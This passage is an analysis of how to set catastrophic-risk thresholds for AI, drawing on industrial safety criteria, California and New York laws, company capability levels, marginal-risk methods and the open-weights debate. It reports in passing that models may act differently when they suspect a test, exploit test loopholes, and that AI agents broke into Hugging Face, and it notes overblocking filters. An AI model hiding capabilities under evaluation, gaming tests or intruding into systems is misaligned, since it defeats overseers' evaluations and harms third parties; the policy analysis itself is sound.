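Neither country treated its line as an absolute limit. When explaining a decision, the Dutch authorities had to compare the plant with these figures, but they could still approve a plant that exceeded them. HSE calls its criterion a guideline to apply with common sense. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, describes a policy of not forcing companies to reduce a risk solely because of the number of people one accident might kill.

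The Netherlands' new Environment and Planning Act has since replaced the test of group risk with zones, drawn around a site, where people would need protection from fire, explosion or toxic gas, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. At least one province, Zuid-Holland, still defines group risk and a reference value for it in its own rules, as its *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels* shows.

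### Extending the lines to a million deaths

HSE's main text gives only one point and refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend it. The simplest way is to assume that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times rarer. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with a slope of −1. The number of deaths multiplied by the tolerated frequency then stays the same at every point:

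N × F = 50 × (1 ÷ 5,000) = 0.01 deaths a year

For a million deaths, F is 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000, or 10⁻⁸ a year. The Dutch formula has a slope of −2 and gives much lower frequencies. The last row below uses 1.2 billion deaths, Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population.

| Deaths in one event | British point, slope −1 | Dutch formula, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
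| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million billion |
| 1.2 billion | 1 in 120 billion | 1 in 1.4 × 10²¹ |

The Dutch figure is 500 times stricter than the British one at 50 deaths and 10 million times stricter at a million deaths. It allows one event that kills a million people in a period more than 70,000 times the age of the universe.

The figures these formulas imply are a poor guide to what a society should tolerate. HSE writes that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A deliberate pandemic is much less like a chemical plant accident than either of those. The extrapolation also goes from 50 deaths to a million, a factor of 20,000, and no chemical plant accident has killed anywhere near a million people.

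Nobody could check whether a real activity met the extended limit either. By the statistical rule used earlier for holders of a pathogen, it takes about 15,000 accident-free years of operation to show that accidents happen less than once in 5,000 years. A thousand similar plants could build up that record in 15 years. A limit of one in 100 million a year would require a record of about 300 million years.

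Regulators disagree about the acceptable frequency of accidents, even on a scale that industry has experienced. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, depending on the country and industry. The strictest figure was Swiss, for fixed installations and tunnels, and the most lenient was British, for transporting dangerous substances. Under the same British rules, such an accident was unacceptable only above 10⁻⁴ a year.

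Regulators agree much more about the acceptable risk to one person than about the acceptable risk to groups. Many limit a person's risk of death to about one in a million a year, and the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) found that European practice had converged on this order of magnitude for the general public. Regulators disagree mainly about how much worse it is when many people die together, which is the question that matters most for catastrophic capabilities.

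### What the slope assumes

A regulator using a slope of −1 treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as equivalent to a hundred accidents that kill ten each, while one using a slope of −2 treats the single large accident as much worse. Under the Dutch formula, the tolerated frequency multiplied by the number of deaths is 10⁻⁴ a year for accidents that kill ten people but only 10⁻⁹ for accidents that kill a million, which in effect gives each death in the larger disaster 100,000 times as much weight.

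The deaths alone do not easily justify so large a difference, since a person who dies in a large disaster loses no more than one who dies in a small accident. A government that spends heavily to prevent one rare disaster may also save fewer lives than it would by making roads safer. But a large disaster causes losses that a count of deaths leaves out. It can overwhelm hospitals, frighten people away from a useful technology and destroy the institutions that would organise the recovery.

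These extra losses don't necessarily grow at a steady rate, so it may be that neither slope is right over the whole range. The tolerated frequency should drop sharply at any point where the harm becomes too great for civilisation to recover, and we couldn't find that point by drawing a straight line through industrial accidents.

HSE comes close to accepting such a drop. It believes society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". A capability with such consequences would be above a threshold set by destructive capacity alone. But HSE doesn't say how many deaths would be too extreme. A ban on everything with any chance of causing extinction would also be impossible to apply, because people can imagine a tiny chance that almost any new technology would cause it.

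### One site or all holders together

The British criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, such as all the chemical units that one company runs on one site. If Britain had 1,000 such sites, each exactly at the limit, every site would meet the criterion, but an accident that killed 50 or more people would happen about every five years.

This matters when a capability spreads. The median forecaster in the survey described earlier put the chance of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage at 0.3 per cent in 2028. The extended British line allows a chance of one in 10 million a year for 100,000 deaths, so the forecast is about 30,000 times the limit if the limit covers the whole world. But if the limit applied separately to each laboratory, 30,000 laboratories could together produce a risk as high as the forecast without any of them breaking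 the rule, because a limit for each holder doesn't restrict the number of holders.

A limit shared by all the holders does. In Sotos's notation, E holders who each have a yearly chance P cause the disaster about E × P times a year. On the slope of −1, the largest tolerable harm is:

N = 0.01 ÷ (E × P)

Suppose P is one in 10 million. With ten holders, the largest tolerable harm is 10,000 deaths. With 1,000 holders it is 100 deaths, and with 100,000 it is one death. This is the kind of threshold people in the debate are looking for, since it falls as more people gain access. With a slope of −2, the threshold would start much lower and fall more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of holders.

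The result depends on keeping the limit on total risk fixed as holders are added. A government might reasonably accept more total risk if 100,000 people gained something valuable from the capability. HSE varies its standards with the cost of avoiding a risk. It is stricter about new houses near a chemical plant than about existing ones, because refusing permission to build is cheaper than making an existing neighbourhood safer. By the same reasoning, the limit could be stricter for a dangerous capability that a developer has not yet released than for one that people already have and use.

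### Turning a tolerable risk into a limit on capability

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability of a given harm over a given period, like a point on a frequency–number curve. AI companies mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice produce a biological weapon. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

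A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then trace the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, for instance by giving technical advice that helps a terrorist group develop and release a pathogen. Finally, it would set the capability threshold at the level of ability that would push the risk over the limit unless the company added safeguards.

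Suppose a government would accept an extra one-in-100,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people, which is the British limit for that number of deaths. If 100 people a year would try such an attack with a model's help, the model reaches the limit when it raises each person's chance of success by one in 10 million. If 10,000 people would try, it reaches the limit when it raises each person's chance by one in a billion. So the same model could be below the limit for a small group of vetted users and above it for the public.

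Koessler and her co-authors give several reasons to start from risk. The public cares about harm, and a model's abilities are only a rough sign of how much harm will follow. Two capabilities that both look alarming may carry very different risks, perhaps because few people want to misuse one of them or defences against it are good. If a company measures the risks from hacking and biology in the same units, such as expected deaths, it can spend its safety budget where it will do the most good. And if it sets its limit before estimating the risk, it will have a harder time persuading itself afterwards that the estimated risk is acceptable.

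They nevertheless don't want a risk estimate alone to decide whether a company may release a model, because such estimates are still very unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on possible attackers, so neither has all the information. Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates if the limit were firm. In the invented example, the estimate changes a hundredfold depending on how many people would try, which nobody knows.

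They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which can be tested more directly, and use risk estimates as one consideration in setting them. A company might keep its old threshold even when its estimate suggests a stricter one, because the capability is very useful or the estimate looks doubtful. If the estimate is above the limit, the company might still have to inform its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

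This is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves a lot of room for judgement, and the people judging may have money at stake. Koessler and her co-authors partly address this by saying that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk, since companies don't bear most of the harm.

Whoever sets the limit must also decide what to compare the risk with. For dangers that existed before AI, the paper recommends counting only *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds. This should be measured as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from sharks. But if each company may assume that its competitors will release dangerous models anyway, each can claim that its own model adds almost no risk. Ten companies could then create a large risk together while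 each stayed within its limit, much like the 1,000 chemical sites.

### The harm levels in AI rules

Lawmakers and companies have already set some thresholds for harm. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text at *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

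The harm must come from a single incident of one of three kinds. In the first, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, it acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, it escapes the control of its developer or user.

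New York's RAISE Act, as first passed by the legislature in 2025, set the line at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law, and its definition of catastrophic risk now appears essentially the same. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a much higher line. Its April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

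| | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Required link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | The model materially contributes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | The developer's model causes or materially enables the harm |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | AI creates a risk that did not already exist in that form or on that scale |

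A law's wording on causation can matter as much as the number of deaths. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to solve one of ten problems in making a weapon, and would probably have solved it anyway with more time. Under a "but-for" test, the developer is responsible only if the harm would not have happened without the model, so here it would probably not be responsible. Under California's wording, the model might still have contributed materially. But the law excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than this general kind of AI model.

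New York's original bill was narrower on this point. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A developer could argue that a mass murder by one user in many millions was not probable, even if the model had been essential to it.

The numbers look like products of negotiation. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version of the bill that set the line at more than 100 people, and the final law set it at more than 50. The danger of AI doesn't change at either figure. The law gives no yearly probability, although HSE's criterion for 50 deaths depends on one. It requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", and leaves each large developer to define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

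### A limit on access or a duty of care

Bostrom's threshold is 24 million times higher than fifty deaths, and the death of everyone alive would be 160 million times higher. Even if OpenAI's "thousands" is read generously as 10,000 deaths, Bostrom's threshold is 120,000 times higher.

If these levels were limits on how destructive a widely available tool could be, they would rule out some ordinary tools. In Nice in 2016, one man killed 86 people with a hired lorry. That is well above California's line, but no country has restricted lorries to a few trusted institutions. People accept wide access to lorries because such attacks are rare and lorries are very useful, and a limit based only on the number of deaths ignores both facts.

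The levels make more sense as points at which a developer has to take special care. The California law, as reproduced by AGORA, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report on those assessments when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers must follow their own published frameworks and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's main duties do not forbid releasing a model above a particular level of danger. The legislature wrote that its aim was more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

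A low line is reasonable for duties like these. Writing a safety plan is a far smaller burden than withholding a useful model from everyone, so the risk of a much smaller disaster can justify requiring one. A plan for preventing 50 deaths may also prevent larger disasters, and a legislature that waited for evidence of a danger to millions might act too late.

The law treats making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so a developer who publishes a model's weights has the same duties as one who offers it through a monitored service. The law does not set a stricter limit on acceptable harm for published weights, even though publishing them puts the model in the hands of more independent holders.

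OpenAI's framework is closer to a limit on access because it ties release to safeguards. Before deploying a model that reaches its "High" level, OpenAI is supposed to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A condition like this can work as a ban if no available safeguard meets it. Filters and account checks might be enough for a model on the company's own servers, but not for a downloadable copy if users could remove them. The framework is still weaker than a legal limit because OpenAI can revise it.

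New York's original bill came closest to a legal limit. It would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act seems to have dropped this ban. Under the ban, a company could have been allowed to offer a model to monitored customers but not to publish its weights, if publishing them made the risk unreasonable. Someone would still have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable and find out what the model could do.

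## Testing whether a capability has crossed the line

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed indirect tests of whether an AI model can help novices build a weapon of mass destruction. The most direct test would be to have novices try to build one, which nobody can responsibly do.

### Tripwire capabilities

One proposal is to choose the worrying capabilities before any model has them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls them *tripwires*. A company would promise that if a model has such a capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. He suggests five conditions for a good tripwire:

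1. A model with the capability would plausibly add to the risks society already faces.
2. Reducing that risk could take difficult protections. If a cheap one were enough, the company could simply adopt it now.
3. Without those protections, there would be more than a trivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
4. The description is precise enough to guide a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice.
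5. A model might have the capability fairly soon.

The damage condition takes defences into account. A model that is very useful for fraud might not meet it, because the first big thefts could lead banks to spend much more on detection before losses became catastrophic.

One of Karnofsky's six tripwires covers basic chemical and biological weapons. A model would cross it if it could advise as well as a human expert, giving someone with a college education and moderate time and money, but no deep expertise, a substantial chance of producing and releasing a potentially catastrophic weapon. In the limit eval, such people would attempt safe laboratory tasks as difficult as those involved in making a weapon, some with the model and some without. The 2025 novice trial approximated this test.

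Cheaper tests, such as written questions, are mainly useful when a model does badly on them, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't guide anyone through the laboratory work. The best models now do extremely well on written biology tests, so these tests no longer offer much reassurance.

A small laboratory test can miss a real danger. Suppose a model enables one novice in 20 to succeed. In a test with ten novices, there is a 60 per cent chance that all of them fail. The test would need 59 novices to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. But if 1,000 people with bad intentions used the same model, about 50 would succeed.

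The model may also behave differently during a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models were more likely than its other recent ones to say they suspected a test. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that performs worse when it detects a test will look safer than it is. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that models also exploit loopholes in tests, which could make them look more capable than they are.

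Success on a limit eval doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because volunteers in a well-stocked laboratory don't face every difficulty an attacker would. Karnofsky still thinks a developer should assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability, since no harder practical test remains. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, and he calls his list a sketch that further analysis may undermine.

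### The levels that companies use

AI companies have turned the same idea into named levels. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the definitions, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

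Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026. The old definition concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new one requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the threshold may now be harder to reach, because a model could make an expert team much more dangerous without being able to replace the world's best specialists.

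OpenAI's two main levels are High and Critical. In the April 2025 version of its framework, a model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at Critical could open new ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains what Critical means for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level.

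Anthropic's models have so far stayed below CB-2, but not always by a clear margin. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in *Claude Fable 5*, the safety document for that model and its more restricted version. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July, and in November it judged that the more capable Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2.

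*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an online review of the November safety document, reproduces some of the evidence. In one exercise, 16 participants had 16 hours for a research task involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

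*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, supports the verdict on the model's risk but asks what result would have changed it. If a company doesn't set a numerical threshold in advance, it can decide after each improvement that the model is still not quite dangerous enough to cross the line. The tests may also fall behind the models. The newest automated CB-2 test the review identifies dates from May 2026 and was released with an older model.

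Even a numerical threshold requires judgement, as another of Anthropic's thresholds shows. The company treats AI that doubles the pace of its AI progress as a separate danger, partly because other dangerous abilities could then arrive too quickly for anyone to prepare. METR estimated that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). Anthropic at first decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, although the interval included 2. The day after the release, it acknowledged in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

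Companies also define capability levels differently. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher level for hacking, although Help Net Security reports that the model rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 previously published software flaws in one of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI uses a different definition, so Anthropic's judgement doesn't show that Astra is the more dangerous model.

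OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes industry-wide thresholds based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This might make models easier to compare. But a good perplexity score does not show whether a model can help with a particular weapon, so companies would still need to test for that directly.

Correctly judging whether a capability has crossed the line protects people only if the company applies the corresponding safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for those chats over 11 months.

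### Marginal risk

A capability that looks alarming may add little to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal (added) risk of publishing a model's weights, and works through two examples.

| Step | Finding flaws in software automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
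|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already use automated tools, some of them free | People have long used Photoshop, and one bot had made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Organisations use several layers of security and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
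| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Open models make it easy for non-experts to depict a specific person, and have caused documented harm |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Nobody can recall the models, but platforms can remove specially adapted versions |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders will keep their better access and use it | People will continue to misuse models that are already public |

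Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the software case and considerable risk for sexual images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show an increase in risk on their own, though their conclusions were not necessarily wrong.

These conclusions can go out of date. The one about software relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, so a model like Astra is a good reason to repeat that analysis. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

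The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the concept of marginal risk in a July 2024 report. The report's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with public model weights than without them, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from models whose weights are already public. The agency concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It wanted officials to keep measuring how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and it did not rule out later restrictions.

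NTIA admitted that this approach might work too slowly. Most research uses models that are already available, so evidence for a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model is public.

Comparing each model with those already available is also a problem because the baseline rises with every release. Suppose each release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of its current level, and a regulator accepts each increase. After 24 releases, the chance is about ten times its original level. A regulator that refused to let the chance more than double from its original level would have blocked the eighth release.

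The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk so that they can judge total risk against it. It adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, is an example of a small increase in a capability that was already high. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical biological knowledge on which the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, so the release added little on this measure. But the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

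The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed models, and much lighter measures for those that are far less capable. This would save effort on weak models. But as the best closed models improve, an open-weight model could be far less capable than they are and still be dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a real problem for one company acting alone, but weakening its safeguards to match its rivals' may increase the total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that some harms, such as those from bad health advice, increase with the number of people who use a less protected model.

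A company's share of the total risk may also be larger than the word "marginal" suggests. The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* counts only three to ten leading AI developers. If ten of them contributed equally to a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, each would add 0.1 percentage points, which is still a large risk for one company to impose on everyone.

### Chokepoints

Advice about a weapon helps an attacker only if they can carry it out. The chokepoint test is to list everything an attacker would still need after getting the advice, and check whether any of it is scarce, slow to use or visible to other people. If so, wide access to the advice may be tolerable.

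Nuclear weapons are the best example. Karnofsky mentions the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. They produced a credible design in the 1960s. A tripwire based on knowledge alone would therefore have gone off decades ago, yet the scarcity of bomb material has helped keep the number of nuclear states small.

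Biology is less clear. Karnofsky accepts that effective restrictions on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, could reduce the danger from a model that crosses his tripwire. But he thinks someone with the right expertise could plausibly make some chemical or biological weapons without materials that are particularly hard to get. Someone applying the test therefore has to consider each weapon separately.

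A visible step helps only if the authorities can respond before the attack. If the attacker still needs weeks of laboratory work after a suspicious purchase, the police may have time to investigate. They probably won't if the remaining work takes an afternoon. Many cyberattacks require little more than a computer and an internet connection, so this test is much less reassuring about hacking.

The controls may also be weaker than they look. Suppose an attacker must place five orders, and suppliers who screen their customers detect half of all suspicious orders. If the checks are independent, the chance of detecting at least one of the five is 97 per cent. But if a single supplier sells everything without screening, the attacker can place all five orders there and none will be detected.

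A chokepoint can disappear without any change in AI, for instance if people could cheaply make DNA at home. A more capable model might also find a route that doesn't need the controlled material, and a test based on known routes would miss it. Governments would have to repeat the test as equipment and models improved.

Physical chokepoints don't depend on how a developer releases a model. A user who removes the safeguards from downloaded weights still has to obtain the materials. Good controls on those materials can therefore raise the level of AI capability at which wide access becomes unsafe.

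### Waiting for a first small disaster

Another approach is to wait for real events to show whether a capability has crossed the line. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that voters and governments hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after one happens. His examples include the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Covid-19. People who worry about AI have limited political influence, so he thinks they should demand early action only when acting after the first warning event would be too late.

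On this view, an attempt by a superintelligent AI to take power calls for early action, because the AI would try to hide its intentions until it was ready. Alexander does not think hacking by criminals with open-weight models calls for the same early action. The criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects the government to act long before the internet collapses.

He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Before AI makes them a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, which might mean an anthrax campaign kills two people instead of one. He expects even this would make the government panic and ban open-weight models. Until then, people would benefit from AI that they really own, and defenders would have a chance to prove him wrong.

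Recent events partly support him. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But companies sometimes act without a disaster of their own. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safety measures. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

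Alexander himself considers the best objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no attempt between the time AI makes them twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective.

How likely this is depends on how often attempts occur. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling took four months, an invented figure, the change would take three years. If attempts averaged one every ten years, the chance of no attempt in that period would be about 74 per cent. At an average of one a year, it would be about 5 per cent.

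Astral Codex Ten gives two replies. The first is that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would make an early warning more likely. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. The second is that hacking alone should alarm people enough. That may not help much with biology, since a government reacting to a wave of hacking could restrict hacking tools but not biological capabilities.

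A warning event also has to be recognisable. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with the developer, so investigators may never learn that AI helped with an attack. They could easily treat a small anthrax case as an ordinary crime.

The argument is weakest when the first success could be the catastrophe. Alexander observes that classic agents such as anthrax, ricin and botulinum don't scale, whereas contagious pathogens do. With a contagious pathogen, better advice might increase the chance that an attempt works without producing any small successes first. Suppose AI raises this chance from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Ten attempts would still have about a 90 per cent chance of all failing, so the hundredfold increase would probably go unnoticed.

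Failed attempts would be useful warnings if the police detected them. But the public might not react to a plot that killed nobody as Alexander expects it to react to deaths. His own rule is that governments should act early on a danger that may give no warning, which could cover contagious weapons as well as a hostile superintelligence.

A ban after a warning would also do little about models that people had already downloaded. It could stop the release of better ones, which would be enough if the public models were still only slightly dangerous. But it would come too late if the attack had taken a year to prepare and much more capable models had appeared in the meantime.

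### The cost of being wrong

Any of these tests can be wrong, which would mean withholding a safe capability or releasing a dangerous one.

False alarms can block useful work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic's filters had blocked so much harmless biology work that the company cut the number of blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 per cent. Safety measures also slow companies down. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost". A false alarm could also harm the public by delaying new medicines and stopping defenders from finding software flaws.

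But developers can correct many of these mistakes. Anthropic changed a filter, and a company that has delayed a release can go ahead later. If a company fails to notice that a model on a monitored service has crossed the line, it can still close accounts or withdraw the model, though perhaps not before someone has caused harm. It can't do either once it has published the model's weights.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that a model has crossed the line, F the cost of withholding a safe model, and M the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Withholding the model has the lower expected cost if:

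q > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a company offers a model through a monitored service. Because the company could end access quickly, failing to detect that the model has crossed the line would be only 9 times as bad as a false alarm. The company should then withhold the model if the chance that it is dangerous is above 10 per cent. If the same mistake would be 999 times as bad with published weights, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent. With a 2 per cent chance of danger, the company could reasonably offer the model to monitored customers but should not publish its weights.

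These numbers are invented, and people who disagree about open models will disagree about F and M. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another prevents little harm, so M is smaller. F is larger if withholding leaves a few companies with lasting control over something everyone needs. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish the weights of advanced models.

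F also grows with the length of the delay. A delay of three months might do fairly little harm and still be long enough to run a larger laboratory trial or check whether suppliers screen their customers. A delay of ten years would deprive many people of a useful tool and give those who kept it time to entrench their position. A company or government that withholds a model on weak evidence should therefore set a date for testing it again.

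## Whether open-weight AI models have reached such a threshold

Open-weight AI models are hard to govern because nobody can recall them. In July 2026 they became the subject of a public dispute. Some American officials reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies defended open models in a letter, and Amodei answered it three days later.

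### The industry letter

The chipmaker Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated 24 July. Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, Fortune (2026) reported. The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI, which mostly sells closed models, was one of the later signatories.

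Most of the letter is about money and independence. Open models let a business or university use advanced AI without training its own, keep its data on its own computers and avoid depending on one supplier. But the signatories also make two claims about safety.

Supporters of open-weight models argue that because attackers will use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. For example, a hospital could run an open model on its own machines to look for flaws in its software, without sending confidential records to an outside company.

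They also argue that keeping a model closed does not make it safe. Someone can still break into or misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. With open models, many researchers can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

An episode in June supports part of this. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the US government allowed only citizens to access Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. A company that had built its products on Fable 5 could do nothing about this, but if it had built them on an open-weight model, it would have kept the weights it had already downloaded. Having several closed suppliers would also have helped, unless the government restricted them all.

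The signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Some signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Hugging Face distributes the models.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei wrote in the statement Anthropic published on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

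His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that an army keeps secret.

He therefore wants to keep powerful chips out of China and stop large-scale *distillation*, or training one model on the outputs of another. He also wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as its developers intend. They would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to some of them because it would also suffer from a biological attack.

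### Where they disagree

Neither side wants a ban, and both want targeted rules against the theft of closed models' abilities. They disagree about when to require evidence. The signatories want to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to test for harm before it can occur.

This difference matters a great deal if the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic, but little if the harm is a series of break-ins that engineers can learn from and repair.

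Amodei opposes banning open models as a category, but mandatory testing could still lead to bans on particular ones. Users can strip most safeguards from downloaded weights, so the only response to a failed test may be not to publish the model. Amodei hopes new training methods will make open models safer, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

The two sides also argue from different examples, and each could be right about its own. The letter's case for defenders is about cybersecurity, and it never mentions biological weapons. Amodei's main counterexample is biology, where he expects defence to take years.

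### How far open models trail closed ones

This dispute would be less urgent if open models were many years behind. Two government bodies have measured the gap using GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require more than ten years' experience. It also had models attack simulated computer networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

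In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, compared models on hacking, programming, science and mathematics. CAISI then looked for the earlier closed model with the most similar results.

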